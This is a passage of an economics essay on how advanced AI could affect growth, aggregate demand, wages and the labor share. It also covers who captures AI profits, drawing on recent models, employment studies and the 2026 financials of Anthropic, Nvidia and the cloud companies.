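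The survey also covered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that in this scenario the median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. AI specialists expected 3.7 and 5.3 percent. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes that growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would leave the economy about a quarter larger by 2050.

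That is a small effect for such capable machines. If half of all tasks cost nothing to perform by 2050 and workers moved to the rest, output would at least double, adding about 3 percentage points to annual growth. The economists' figures make sense if capable AI remains expensive to run, if workers have trouble moving to other tasks, or if firms take decades to reorganize. In their written answers, the economists emphasized slow adoption. The survey closed months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they might now consider rapid progress more likely. That alone would not change their growth forecasts much, because they expected moderate growth even with rapid progress.

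### Whether anyone could buy the output

These growth models mostly assume that someone will buy what is produced. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examines the worry that people without wages could not afford what the machines make. He describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Machines take over both jobs, and the workers lose their wages. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 items produce 200.

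In his numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, while owners spend 20 cents. Workers receive 60 percent of income, so on average people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend 38 in total regardless of income. Output is therefore

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

AGI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which reduces average spending to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Prices fall by 30 percent, but there is a limit to how many more goods people can use, so spending that does not depend on income rises only from 38 to 40. Output drops to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

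This version leaves out investment, but owners who don't want more fish could still order robots and data centers. When Imas adds investment, owners would have to invest more than half of output to keep output at 100, compared with 15 percent before AGI. If they expected too few customers to justify investing that much, and interest rates could not fall far enough to persuade them, output would shrink to about 37.

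Trammell and Korinek's analysis of saving suggests that owners would have a strong reason to invest on that scale, because investment earns a high return when robots can build more robots. In their models, saving falls enough to stop the acceleration only if people become so satisfied that even an enormous increase in future consumption would not persuade them to save. The demand problem therefore depends largely on whether rich people's wants have a limit.

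Imas himself thinks AGI is unlikely to shrink the economy. He argues that for it to shrink, wages would have to lose much of their share of income, that people have always found new things to want, and that governments would probably respond first. The necessary loss in wages' share depends on how much more people buy as prices fall. In his example they buy only a little more, so output falls below 100 once the workers' share drops from 60 percent to less than about 57. If the spending that does not depend on income rose to 76.5 instead of 40, output would stay at 100 even with the workers' share at 5 percent. With that spending at 40, output would be about 105 if a public fund passed enough of the owners' income to workers to restore their 60 percent share. Imas favors a sovereign wealth fund for this reason. Without such a response, weak demand could still slow growth.

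He also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, so younger generations save too little and the stock of capital shrinks. This is the opposite of the first danger, too little spending, so a policy that cures one could worsen the other. A fund that kept its capital invested and paid out only part of the returns would guard against both.

### What the economy shows so far

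American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. In 2025, growth was 0.1 percent in the first quarter, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the last, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

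Output per hour is a better guide to what AI has done. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for American business outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 percent |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3 percent |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 percent |
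| Since 1947 | 2.2 percent |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to about its postwar average. AI may have contributed, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, even if TFP does not change. In manufacturing, where robots that could replace workers would probably appear early, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the past year.

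The effect on investment is much clearer. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that spending on information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) puts the revised growth of all business investment at 16.1 percent. Building a data center raises GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses it profitably. But many of the chips and servers come from Asia, and buying an imported chip adds nothing to American GDP.

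Firms may also buy AI equipment without using it well. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. As of December 2026, economists and policymakers still expected the investment boom to raise productivity significantly (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

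There is also no shortage of buyers yet. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter. According to 牛, high-income households drove most of the increase after share prices rose, so wealthy people evidently still have things they want to buy. Their spending could fall if AI companies lost value.

These figures show that explosive growth has not already begun. They are also evidence against the fast simulation by Jones and Tonetti as a description of the present, since it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year and business output grew by 2.6 percent over the past year. But we cannot tell from them whether Acemoglu's estimate or the economists' forecasts are more accurate. The first estimate of the past year's productivity growth, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points below the current one,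 and that revision is more than three times the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicted. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, is also consistent with the figures.

The figures also cannot rule out a sudden acceleration, because automated research could advance a long way inside AI companies before it affected GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks almost the same for 75 years as one in which some tasks always need people. Trammell and Korinek therefore look for earlier signs, such as information technology rapidly becoming a larger part of the capital stock and the industries that supply robots starting to expand explosively. Data up to 2025 showed neither. Equipment spending has surged since then, which is a reason to check the first sign again, but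 fast growth in the production of physical goods would also require the second.

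## What AGI would do to wages and the labor share

Workers' total pay equals output multiplied by the labor share. If an economy produces 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, workers receive 60. If AGI raises output to 1,000 but the labor share falls to 5 percent, they receive 50. At that share, output would have to grow twelvefold to keep their pay at 60, which would take about 125 years at 2 percent annual growth, 26 years at 10 percent and 9.5 years at 30 percent.

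Fast growth therefore does not guarantee rising pay. The formula is true by definition, so predicting wages also requires a model of how automation changes output and the labor share.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a column of numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. People can do every task, but machines can do only the simpler ones, up to a limit that rises as computers improve. The tasks are complements, so cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

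Automation pushes wages in two directions. It raises output, which makes the tasks people still do more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer of those tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, machines can supply ten times as much work as people. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent as that share rises to 91 percent. At that point, there is as much human work available for each human task as machine work for each automated one. People then earn only what a machine would earn for the same work, even though only people can do the remaining 9 percent of tasks.

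More machines would postpone the fall. If machines could supply twenty times as much work as people, workers would stay scarce until machines could do 95 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the parameters that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

| Share of the remaining tasks that firms automate each year | Wage growth per year |
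|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 12 percent | 12 percent |
| 15 percent | 6 percent |
| More than 18 percent | None, after a collapse |

In the simulations, faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9 percent a year. Above that rate, firms cannot build machines quickly enough. When automation proceeds at 12 percent a year, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12 percent, so workers grow richer quickly while their share of income shrinks. These growth rates are high because each simulated machine produces half its own value every year.

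In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If they take five years, the collapse comes after about three. Under their parameters, wages end up about 64 percent below their starting level and stay there while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people. Wages still collapse, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A government that saw wages plunge would have trouble telling whether they would recover, and it would have to support people either way.

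Scarce resources worsen the outlook for wages. If owners of minerals or land receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even when firms automate only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Automating research improves the outlook, because better technology makes people more productive too. Korinek and Suh also find that deliberately slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but society gives up a growing share of its output.

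### Why wages might end up higher

Restrepo's result is more hopeful for wages, though not for the labor share. In his model, a person's wage converges to the value of the compute that could replicate their work, the same limit that applied to the doctor in Smith's example.

In Restrepo's model, the price of compute settles at a positive level, rather than falling toward zero, as companies build more of it. Once machines can do all the essential work, an economy with twice the compute can make about twice as much of everything, so another unit remains useful.

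The labor share still shrinks as computing power grows faster than human work. Workers receive at most half of income if machines do as much computing as all workers' brains together, and at most 1 percent if machines do 99 times as much. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations per second, compared with at most about 10^28 for all human brains together.

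To show that total wages need not fall, he imagines moving 1 percent of workers to a zone without AGI, where they work exactly as before and produce what they used to earn. Competitive markets already make total output as large as possible, so the move cannot raise it. The rest of the economy must therefore lose at least as much as these workers produce in the zone, which means they are worth at least their old wages in the economy with AGI.

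This argument concerns total wages, so some workers can lose while others gain more. It also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If the zone needs farmland, it has to outbid data centers and robot factories for it. Restrepo notes that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but workers who rent rather than own land could be worse off.

The contrast with Korinek and Suh comes mostly from the models' different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which people do everything without machines. Today's workers earn more than they would in that economy because they have trucks and power tools. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after a collapse is also what a person can produce without machines. The two models therefore have much the same wage floor, which could be far below what people earn now. Workers in a zone without AGI would have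 to compete with AI companies to rent trucks and tools. If AGI made those rents rise sharply, wages would fall. If capital stayed cheap, or better technology made people more productive, wages could rise above today's level.

Restrepo also distinguishes two paths to AGI. If software can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, a breakthrough can cut the pay of an entire profession at once. People who trained for ten years would lose most of the value of their training when software became able to do the last task that only they could do. Insurance against such losses would be useful even if average wages were rising.

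### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Models of the distant future give little guidance on the next few years. Korinek and colleagues model the United States only until 2030, in a September 2026 paper published by the Anthropic Institute. In their model, AI can take over tasks from the 62 percent of workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, teachers and office staff, but not from the rest, such as builders and cleaners. Workers who lose cognitive jobs must look for new work, mostly in noncognitive occupations, and some remain unemployed for a while.

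The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it helps, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks it creates for people. They also differ in how hard it is to change occupations and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, share of all tasks | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
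| Share of the work on those tasks that uses AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | More than 100 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
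| Labor share | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent (30 percent times 40 percent) of the work that people used to do. This raises total factor productivity by about 3 percent. Most of the remaining increase in GDP comes from extra investment, because AI makes capital more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by almost 10 percent, but so many people lose their jobs that total pay barely changes. Cognitive workers as a group receive 31 percent less than they would have without AI. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, could make up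 their loss.

Korinek and colleagues base their starting point on data. They estimate from people's use of Claude that AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and from business surveys that people used it for about 10 percent of the work on those tasks. The figures for 2030 are assumptions, though history is some guide to how fast new human tasks appear. The creation of new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but fell to about half its pace over the next 30 years. The extreme scenario assumes that new tasks stop appearing.

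The most important uncertainty is how much the supply of capital grows when returns rise. In the main version, it grows 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in capital's rental price, and the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If supply grows only 1 percent, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at the old price, the wage is 30 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high figure for supply growth because companies can build data centers in a year or two with money from all over the world. Shortages of electricity or chips would justify a lower one.

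Less impressive AI can also hurt workers. One case combines the substantial scenario's moderately useful AI with the extreme scenario's heavy automation and difficult job searches, and assumes that capital responds slowly. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Replacing cognitive workers' lost income would take 84 percent of the economic gain. There is little new wealth to share because firms replace people with machines that are only somewhat cheaper.

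How quickly wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust immediately, cognitive pay is 42 percent lower, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay is slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new occupations. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. About 30 percent thought it would save no time, even on suitable tasks.

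When Korinek and colleagues put these answers into their model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions. The survey did not ask about GDP or wages, so the results combine the public's expectations about AI with economists' assumptions about everything else.

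Several of the model's omissions probably make it too optimistic about workers. It assumes that robots do not improve rapidly, so builders' jobs are safe, that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, and that people who lose their pay do not reduce demand for what others produce. It also leaves out financial crises, politics and catastrophes. Other omissions could make it too optimistic or too pessimistic. For example, in the model AI research does not speed up automation, and machines do not get better at tasks they already do. Better performance on those tasks could raise both growth and the labor share.

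### What employment records show so far

All three scenarios start with AI doing about 1.4 percent of the work in mid-2026, so even the extreme scenario predicts small overall effects so far. If AI is already affecting jobs, the signs should appear first in particular groups.

The best-known evidence concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the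 others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to have Claude do a whole task, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly used it as an assistant. Base pay changed little, though this measure excludes bonuses and shares, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

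The decline amounts to well under 1 percent of all jobs, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. Total employment at these firms grew by 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations.

It is also unclear how much of the decline AI caused. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups is about 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The data cannot show whether graduates are having a hard time because of AI or for other reasons.

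*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another objection, that the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed and other occupations followed different paths during the pandemic. But they find that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations by then, so the later decline was more than a return to normal.

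Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data from 21 states. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 percent relative to the comparison groups. But the same measure fell by 15 to 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Young workers in these industries evidently fare worse when firms cut back, whether or not AI is the cause.

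The recent fall, however, came without a recession and was unusually large for a period without one. In the earlier episodes, exposed industries also lost older workers, which does not seem to have happened this time. These differences make AI a more plausible cause but do not prove that it is one. The size of the fall is also uncertain. In a national household survey, Meng and Chen find a relative decline of 12 percent when they compare national totals, but only 2 percent when they give each combination of state, month and occupation equal weight.

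*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several other American studies, which also disagree. Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in household survey data. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and total pay rose on average in more exposed sectors, but fell where AI replaced workers more directly.

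The strongest evidence against a large early effect comes from Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked their answers to official employment records. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports no effect on earnings or hours, even among intensive users and in early-career jobs. The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Employers did, however, reorganize work and create new tasks, such as producing content with AI.

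The Danish study measures who used AI, whereas the American studies infer exposure from a person's occupation or industry. But comparing users with non-users can miss changes that affect both, such as a general reluctance to hire beginners. Its two years of data also end before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves. The study is good evidence that early chatbots did not lower pay in Denmark, but weak evidence about the effects of 2026's agents.

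### Work that people want other people to do

Some jobs might survive full automation because people want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Restrepo mentions live performances and hospitality, but doubts that the preference is always so strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most patients mainly want to get well, so their preference for a human might protect only part of a doctor's work.

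How much income such jobs could support depends on how rich machines make everyone else. Imagine an economy with an income of 100. Workers receive 60, including 10 for work that customers insist on having people do. Machines then take over everything else, and all workers move into the protected jobs, which now supply six times as many services. The usual formula gives these figures for workers' total pay:

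| Human services and other goods | Output of other goods doubles | Output of other goods grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | 8 | 146 |
| Substitutes (elasticity 2) | 37 | 76 |

If other output only doubles, there are too many singers and waiters for customers to pay them well. Their pay might not fall as low as 8, because some could earn more doing work that machines also do. If other output grows tenfold, workers earn more than the original 60 in both cases, although their share of income is only 16 or 8 percent. Income from human services could therefore replace today's wages in a very rich economy, but not in one that is only twice as rich.

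The gains might also be very uneven. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where some workers are easier for machines to replace than others, a shrinking group of the hardest to replace earns ever more while most workers' pay collapses.

A fast-growing economy may also spend little on human services because it uses so much of its output to build more machines. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that people eventually reinvest 56 percent of output. If they spent a tenth of the remaining 44 percent on work done by people, workers would receive 4.4 percent of output, and the economy would have to become almost fourteen times as large to match today's total pay. At 18 percent growth that would take about 16 years, during which most workers would need another source of income.

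## Who captures the profits from AI

Income that stops going to workers goes instead to the owners of assets such as AI models, data centers, chip designs or the land under power stations. Competition can erode some of these incomes much more easily than others. Who owns the assets also matters, since some belong to pension funds and others to a handful of founders.

### Where a dollar spent on AI goes

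A law firm might pay $200 for a tool that reviews contracts. If the toolmaker has no model of its own, it might spend $100 of this on access to Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company's revenue was $17 billion, so almost $59 of the $100 would go to data centers. ARPU's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that chips account for about 56 percent of spending on AI infrastructure, which would be $33 of the $59. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, earned $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. At these rates, Nvidia would keep about $19 of the law firm's money as profit if it supplied all the chips, and Anthropic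 would lose $3.

This account is simplified, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, data center operators earn their own margin, and part of the computing goes into training future models. But the contrast between the two companies still holds. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the product, was 74.8 percent. At that margin, a chip that costs $25 to make would sell for about $100. Some of the difference pays for research, but much of the rest is probably economic rent, because customers can't get enough comparable chips elsewhere.

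Anthropic's revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, yet it made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and took a $2 billion noncash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, Anthropic paid suppliers with spare capacity about $1.7 billion extra to get compute quickly.

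OpenAI has paid its suppliers heavily too. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in May that suppliers of infrastructure captured nearly all the value from AI until 2025, and that model developers began to capture it in 2026, according to Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026). Anthropic's first operating profit, in the second quarter, supports his argument. But Nvidia's profit roughly doubled over the past year, so the developers' gains have not yet come at its expense.

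Companies that build services on AI models get a comparatively small share of the profits, according to TBR's *Closing the Gap*. One likely reason is that rivals can build similar services on the same models.

### Companies that profit at several stages

Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic in three ways, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They rent computers to Anthropic, which has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, even if it doesn't use the capacity. They also resell Claude through their cloud services and keep a fee. Sales through cloud services, including Microsoft's, made up 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Finally, they own shares in Anthropic. When the shares began trading in November,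 Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent.

If profits move from data centers to model developers, a good part of them will still go to Amazon and Google. Both companies also sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and may put their own need for computers ahead of Anthropic's.

Bulletin 122 of the Bank for International Settlements describes the largest AI firms as active in most or all parts of the supply chain. They can bundle products and enter a neighboring market faster than smaller rivals. A cloud company can also keep all the revenue from a model that someone else developed. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI has received none since the two companies renegotiated their agreement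 in April 2026.

### Whether competition will erode the profits

Buyers of AI are unusually free to leave their provider. Anthropic has to pay for computing power for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It also has to keep improving its models, since more than 80 percent of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). The best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders, so a company that charged a high price for last year's model would soon face a nearly free alternative.

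Prices are already falling. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. Customers' real savings may be larger, since new models often do more for the same price.

However, these customers mostly stay and buy more. Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. They evidently care more about having the newest model than about price, which helps the companies that can keep producing it. China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open-weight models, have only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That figure understates their effect, because a free model can limit what other companies charge even if it brings its developer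 no revenue.

The cost of developing the most advanced AI favors large companies. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and each task costs $1 to run. A developer that sells 10 billion tasks has to charge $2 per task to break even, while one that sells 1 billion has to charge $11. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* puts the largest cloud companies' yearly investment in AI at $235 billion in 2024 and $775 billion in 2026. The top AI developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI thinks their share could become much larger within a few years, which might leave less compute for new rivals.

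AI that speeds up its owner's research could matter more than any of this. Suppose models improve by 10 points on some test every six months, and the followers are six months behind the leader. If AI doubles the pace of research for everyone, the followers are still six months behind, but the gap is now 20 points. If it helps only the leader, they also fall more than six months behind. Anthropic told investors that it may soon reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads automated research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Even if Anthropic automates its research, it could still lose, because its rivals are automating theirs too.

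Several figures would show whether competition is winning:

| Measure | Late 2026 | Sign of stronger competition |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross margin | 74.8 percent; Nvidia expects 71 to 72 percent next quarter | It keeps falling as more chips reach the market |
| Anthropic's operating margin, before share-based pay and the donation charge | 15 percent, down from 19 percent | It stays low after cheaper long-term compute arrives |
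| Chinese firms' AI revenue compared with OpenAI and Anthropic's | About 10 percent | It rises, or the leaders cut prices to prevent this |

The forecast for Nvidia comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). No single company's margin is enough to show who captures the profits from AI. Anthropic's could stay low because it passes savings on to customers, or because the companies that rent it computing power raise their prices. We could conclude that buyers were gaining only if prices fell along with margins.

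The evidence so far suggests that competition is strong among AI developers and much weaker among chipmakers. Investors still seem to expect developers to become very profitable. Anthropic's first share price valued it at $1.5 trillion. A 5 percent annual return on that value would require a yearly profit of $75 billion, more than its current yearly revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) calculates that the company needs revenue in the hundreds of billions just to recoup its compute commitments. Shareholders had similar hopes during the dot-com boom, and Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep little of the value they create is a reason to doubt that AI investors will be right.

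### Who owns the companies

Anthropic's public offering let ordinary investors buy in, but only after Amazon and Google had made a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion. The offering raised $81.3 billion, or about 5 percent of the company's value. Votes are also not allocated in proportion to ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the seven founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, through a share that has no claim on profits. A trust can elect most of the board, and Amazon and Google's shares have no votes.

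Many people own a little of these companies without knowing it, because pension funds that track the American stock market hold Nvidia, Amazon and Google. But share ownership is very unequal. According to the Federal Reserve's household accounts, the richest tenth of Americans have for years owned well over four-fifths of the shares and funds that households hold outside workplace pensions. The poorest half own about 1 percent.

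Pensions spread the gains further, though mostly to people who have had good jobs. If AI profits raise share prices by 20 percent, someone with $500,000 of shares in a retirement account gains $100,000, someone with $20,000 gains $4,000, and someone who never had an account gains nothing. A retired teacher whose pension depends on years of service might also gain nothing, because higher returns mainly reduce what the employer has to pay in.

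Much of the profit from American companies also goes to investors abroad. Researchers at the Tax Policy Center, an American think tank, estimated that foreign investors owned about 40 percent of American corporate stock in 2019, while retirement accounts owned roughly 30 percent. An American company's profits can therefore benefit a pensioner in Norway more than an American who owns no stock.

Even equal ownership of AI companies would not yet replace anyone's wages. Nvidia's profit, at its latest quarterly rate, comes to about $770 a year for each American.

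### How gains can be smaller than losses

AI redistributes wages as well as profits. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which building AI takes people away from other work, such as engineers who would otherwise design bridges. In the model, wages fall with the price of AI for workers it can replace, such as translators. Wages rise for the people who build AI, because AI companies and other employers compete for them. For workers who neither build AI nor compete with it, such as nurses, pay rises in line with output.

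The table leaves out the third group and starts with an economy in which replaceable workers and builders each earn 50. AI productivity is the number of replaceable workers whose work one builder can automate. At a productivity of 1, AI is only just worth using. Jackson and Kanik's equations then give:

| AI productivity and market | Total income | Replaceable workers | AI builders | Monopolist's profit |
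|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 2, competition | 106 | 35 | 71 | none |
| 4, competition | 125 | 25 | 100 | none |
| 4, monopoly | 119 | 35 | 72 | 12 |
| 9, competition | 167 | 17 | 150 | none |
| 9, monopoly | 149 | 27 | 93 | 29 |

With competition and a productivity of 2, the builders gain 21 and replaceable workers lose 15, so the economy grows by 6. Growth is small because a quarter of the builders have left other useful work. A tax of about 21 percent on the builders' pay could restore what the replaceable workers lost. The rate needed peaks at 25 percent when productivity reaches 4, then declines because the builders' pay grows faster than the others' losses. Keeping the two groups' pay equal is more ambitious and would require a tax that keeps rising as productivity increases.

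A monopolist produces less AI to charge more for it. That slows the fall in replaceable workers' pay but makes the economy smaller. It also changes which taxes could compensate those workers. At a productivity of 4, they have lost 15 and the monopolist earns only 12, so a tax that took almost all the profit would not be enough, and the government would have to tax the builders too. At 9, the profit of 29 covers the loss of 23. Jackson and Kanik find that the profit becomes large enough to compensate workers at a productivity of about 5.9 in this version of the model. A government that planned to compensate workers only from AI companies' profits could therefore run short when the first people lost income.

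The model makes sharing the profits from AI look easier than it would be, because in the model people work just as much whatever the tax, and engineers never move abroad to avoid it. The model also leaves out chipmakers. Nvidia's profits suggest that chipmakers can earn large rents early, even while the companies selling AI make little profit.

With AGI, AI could also do the builders' work. Jackson and Kanik point out that their reasoning also applies to other scarce inputs to AI production, such as computers, energy and land. The gains in the builders' column would then go increasingly to the owners of these inputs, and a tax on those gains would have to fall on these owners.

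### What competition policy can do

Lina Khan opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI deals when she ran the Federal Trade Commission. In November she said that their stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. A competition authority could forbid a cloud company from using what it learns by reselling Claude to price its own models, or require it to offer rivals computers on equal terms. It could also review purchases that might weaken a source of competition. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, and a regulator might reasonably ask whether those models would still run equally well on other companies' chips.

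Breaking up a model developer is harder to justify, because three companies that each train a $10 billion model spend $30 billion to produce what may be nearly the same thing. Rules that help customers switch developers would preserve more of the savings from size than a breakup would.

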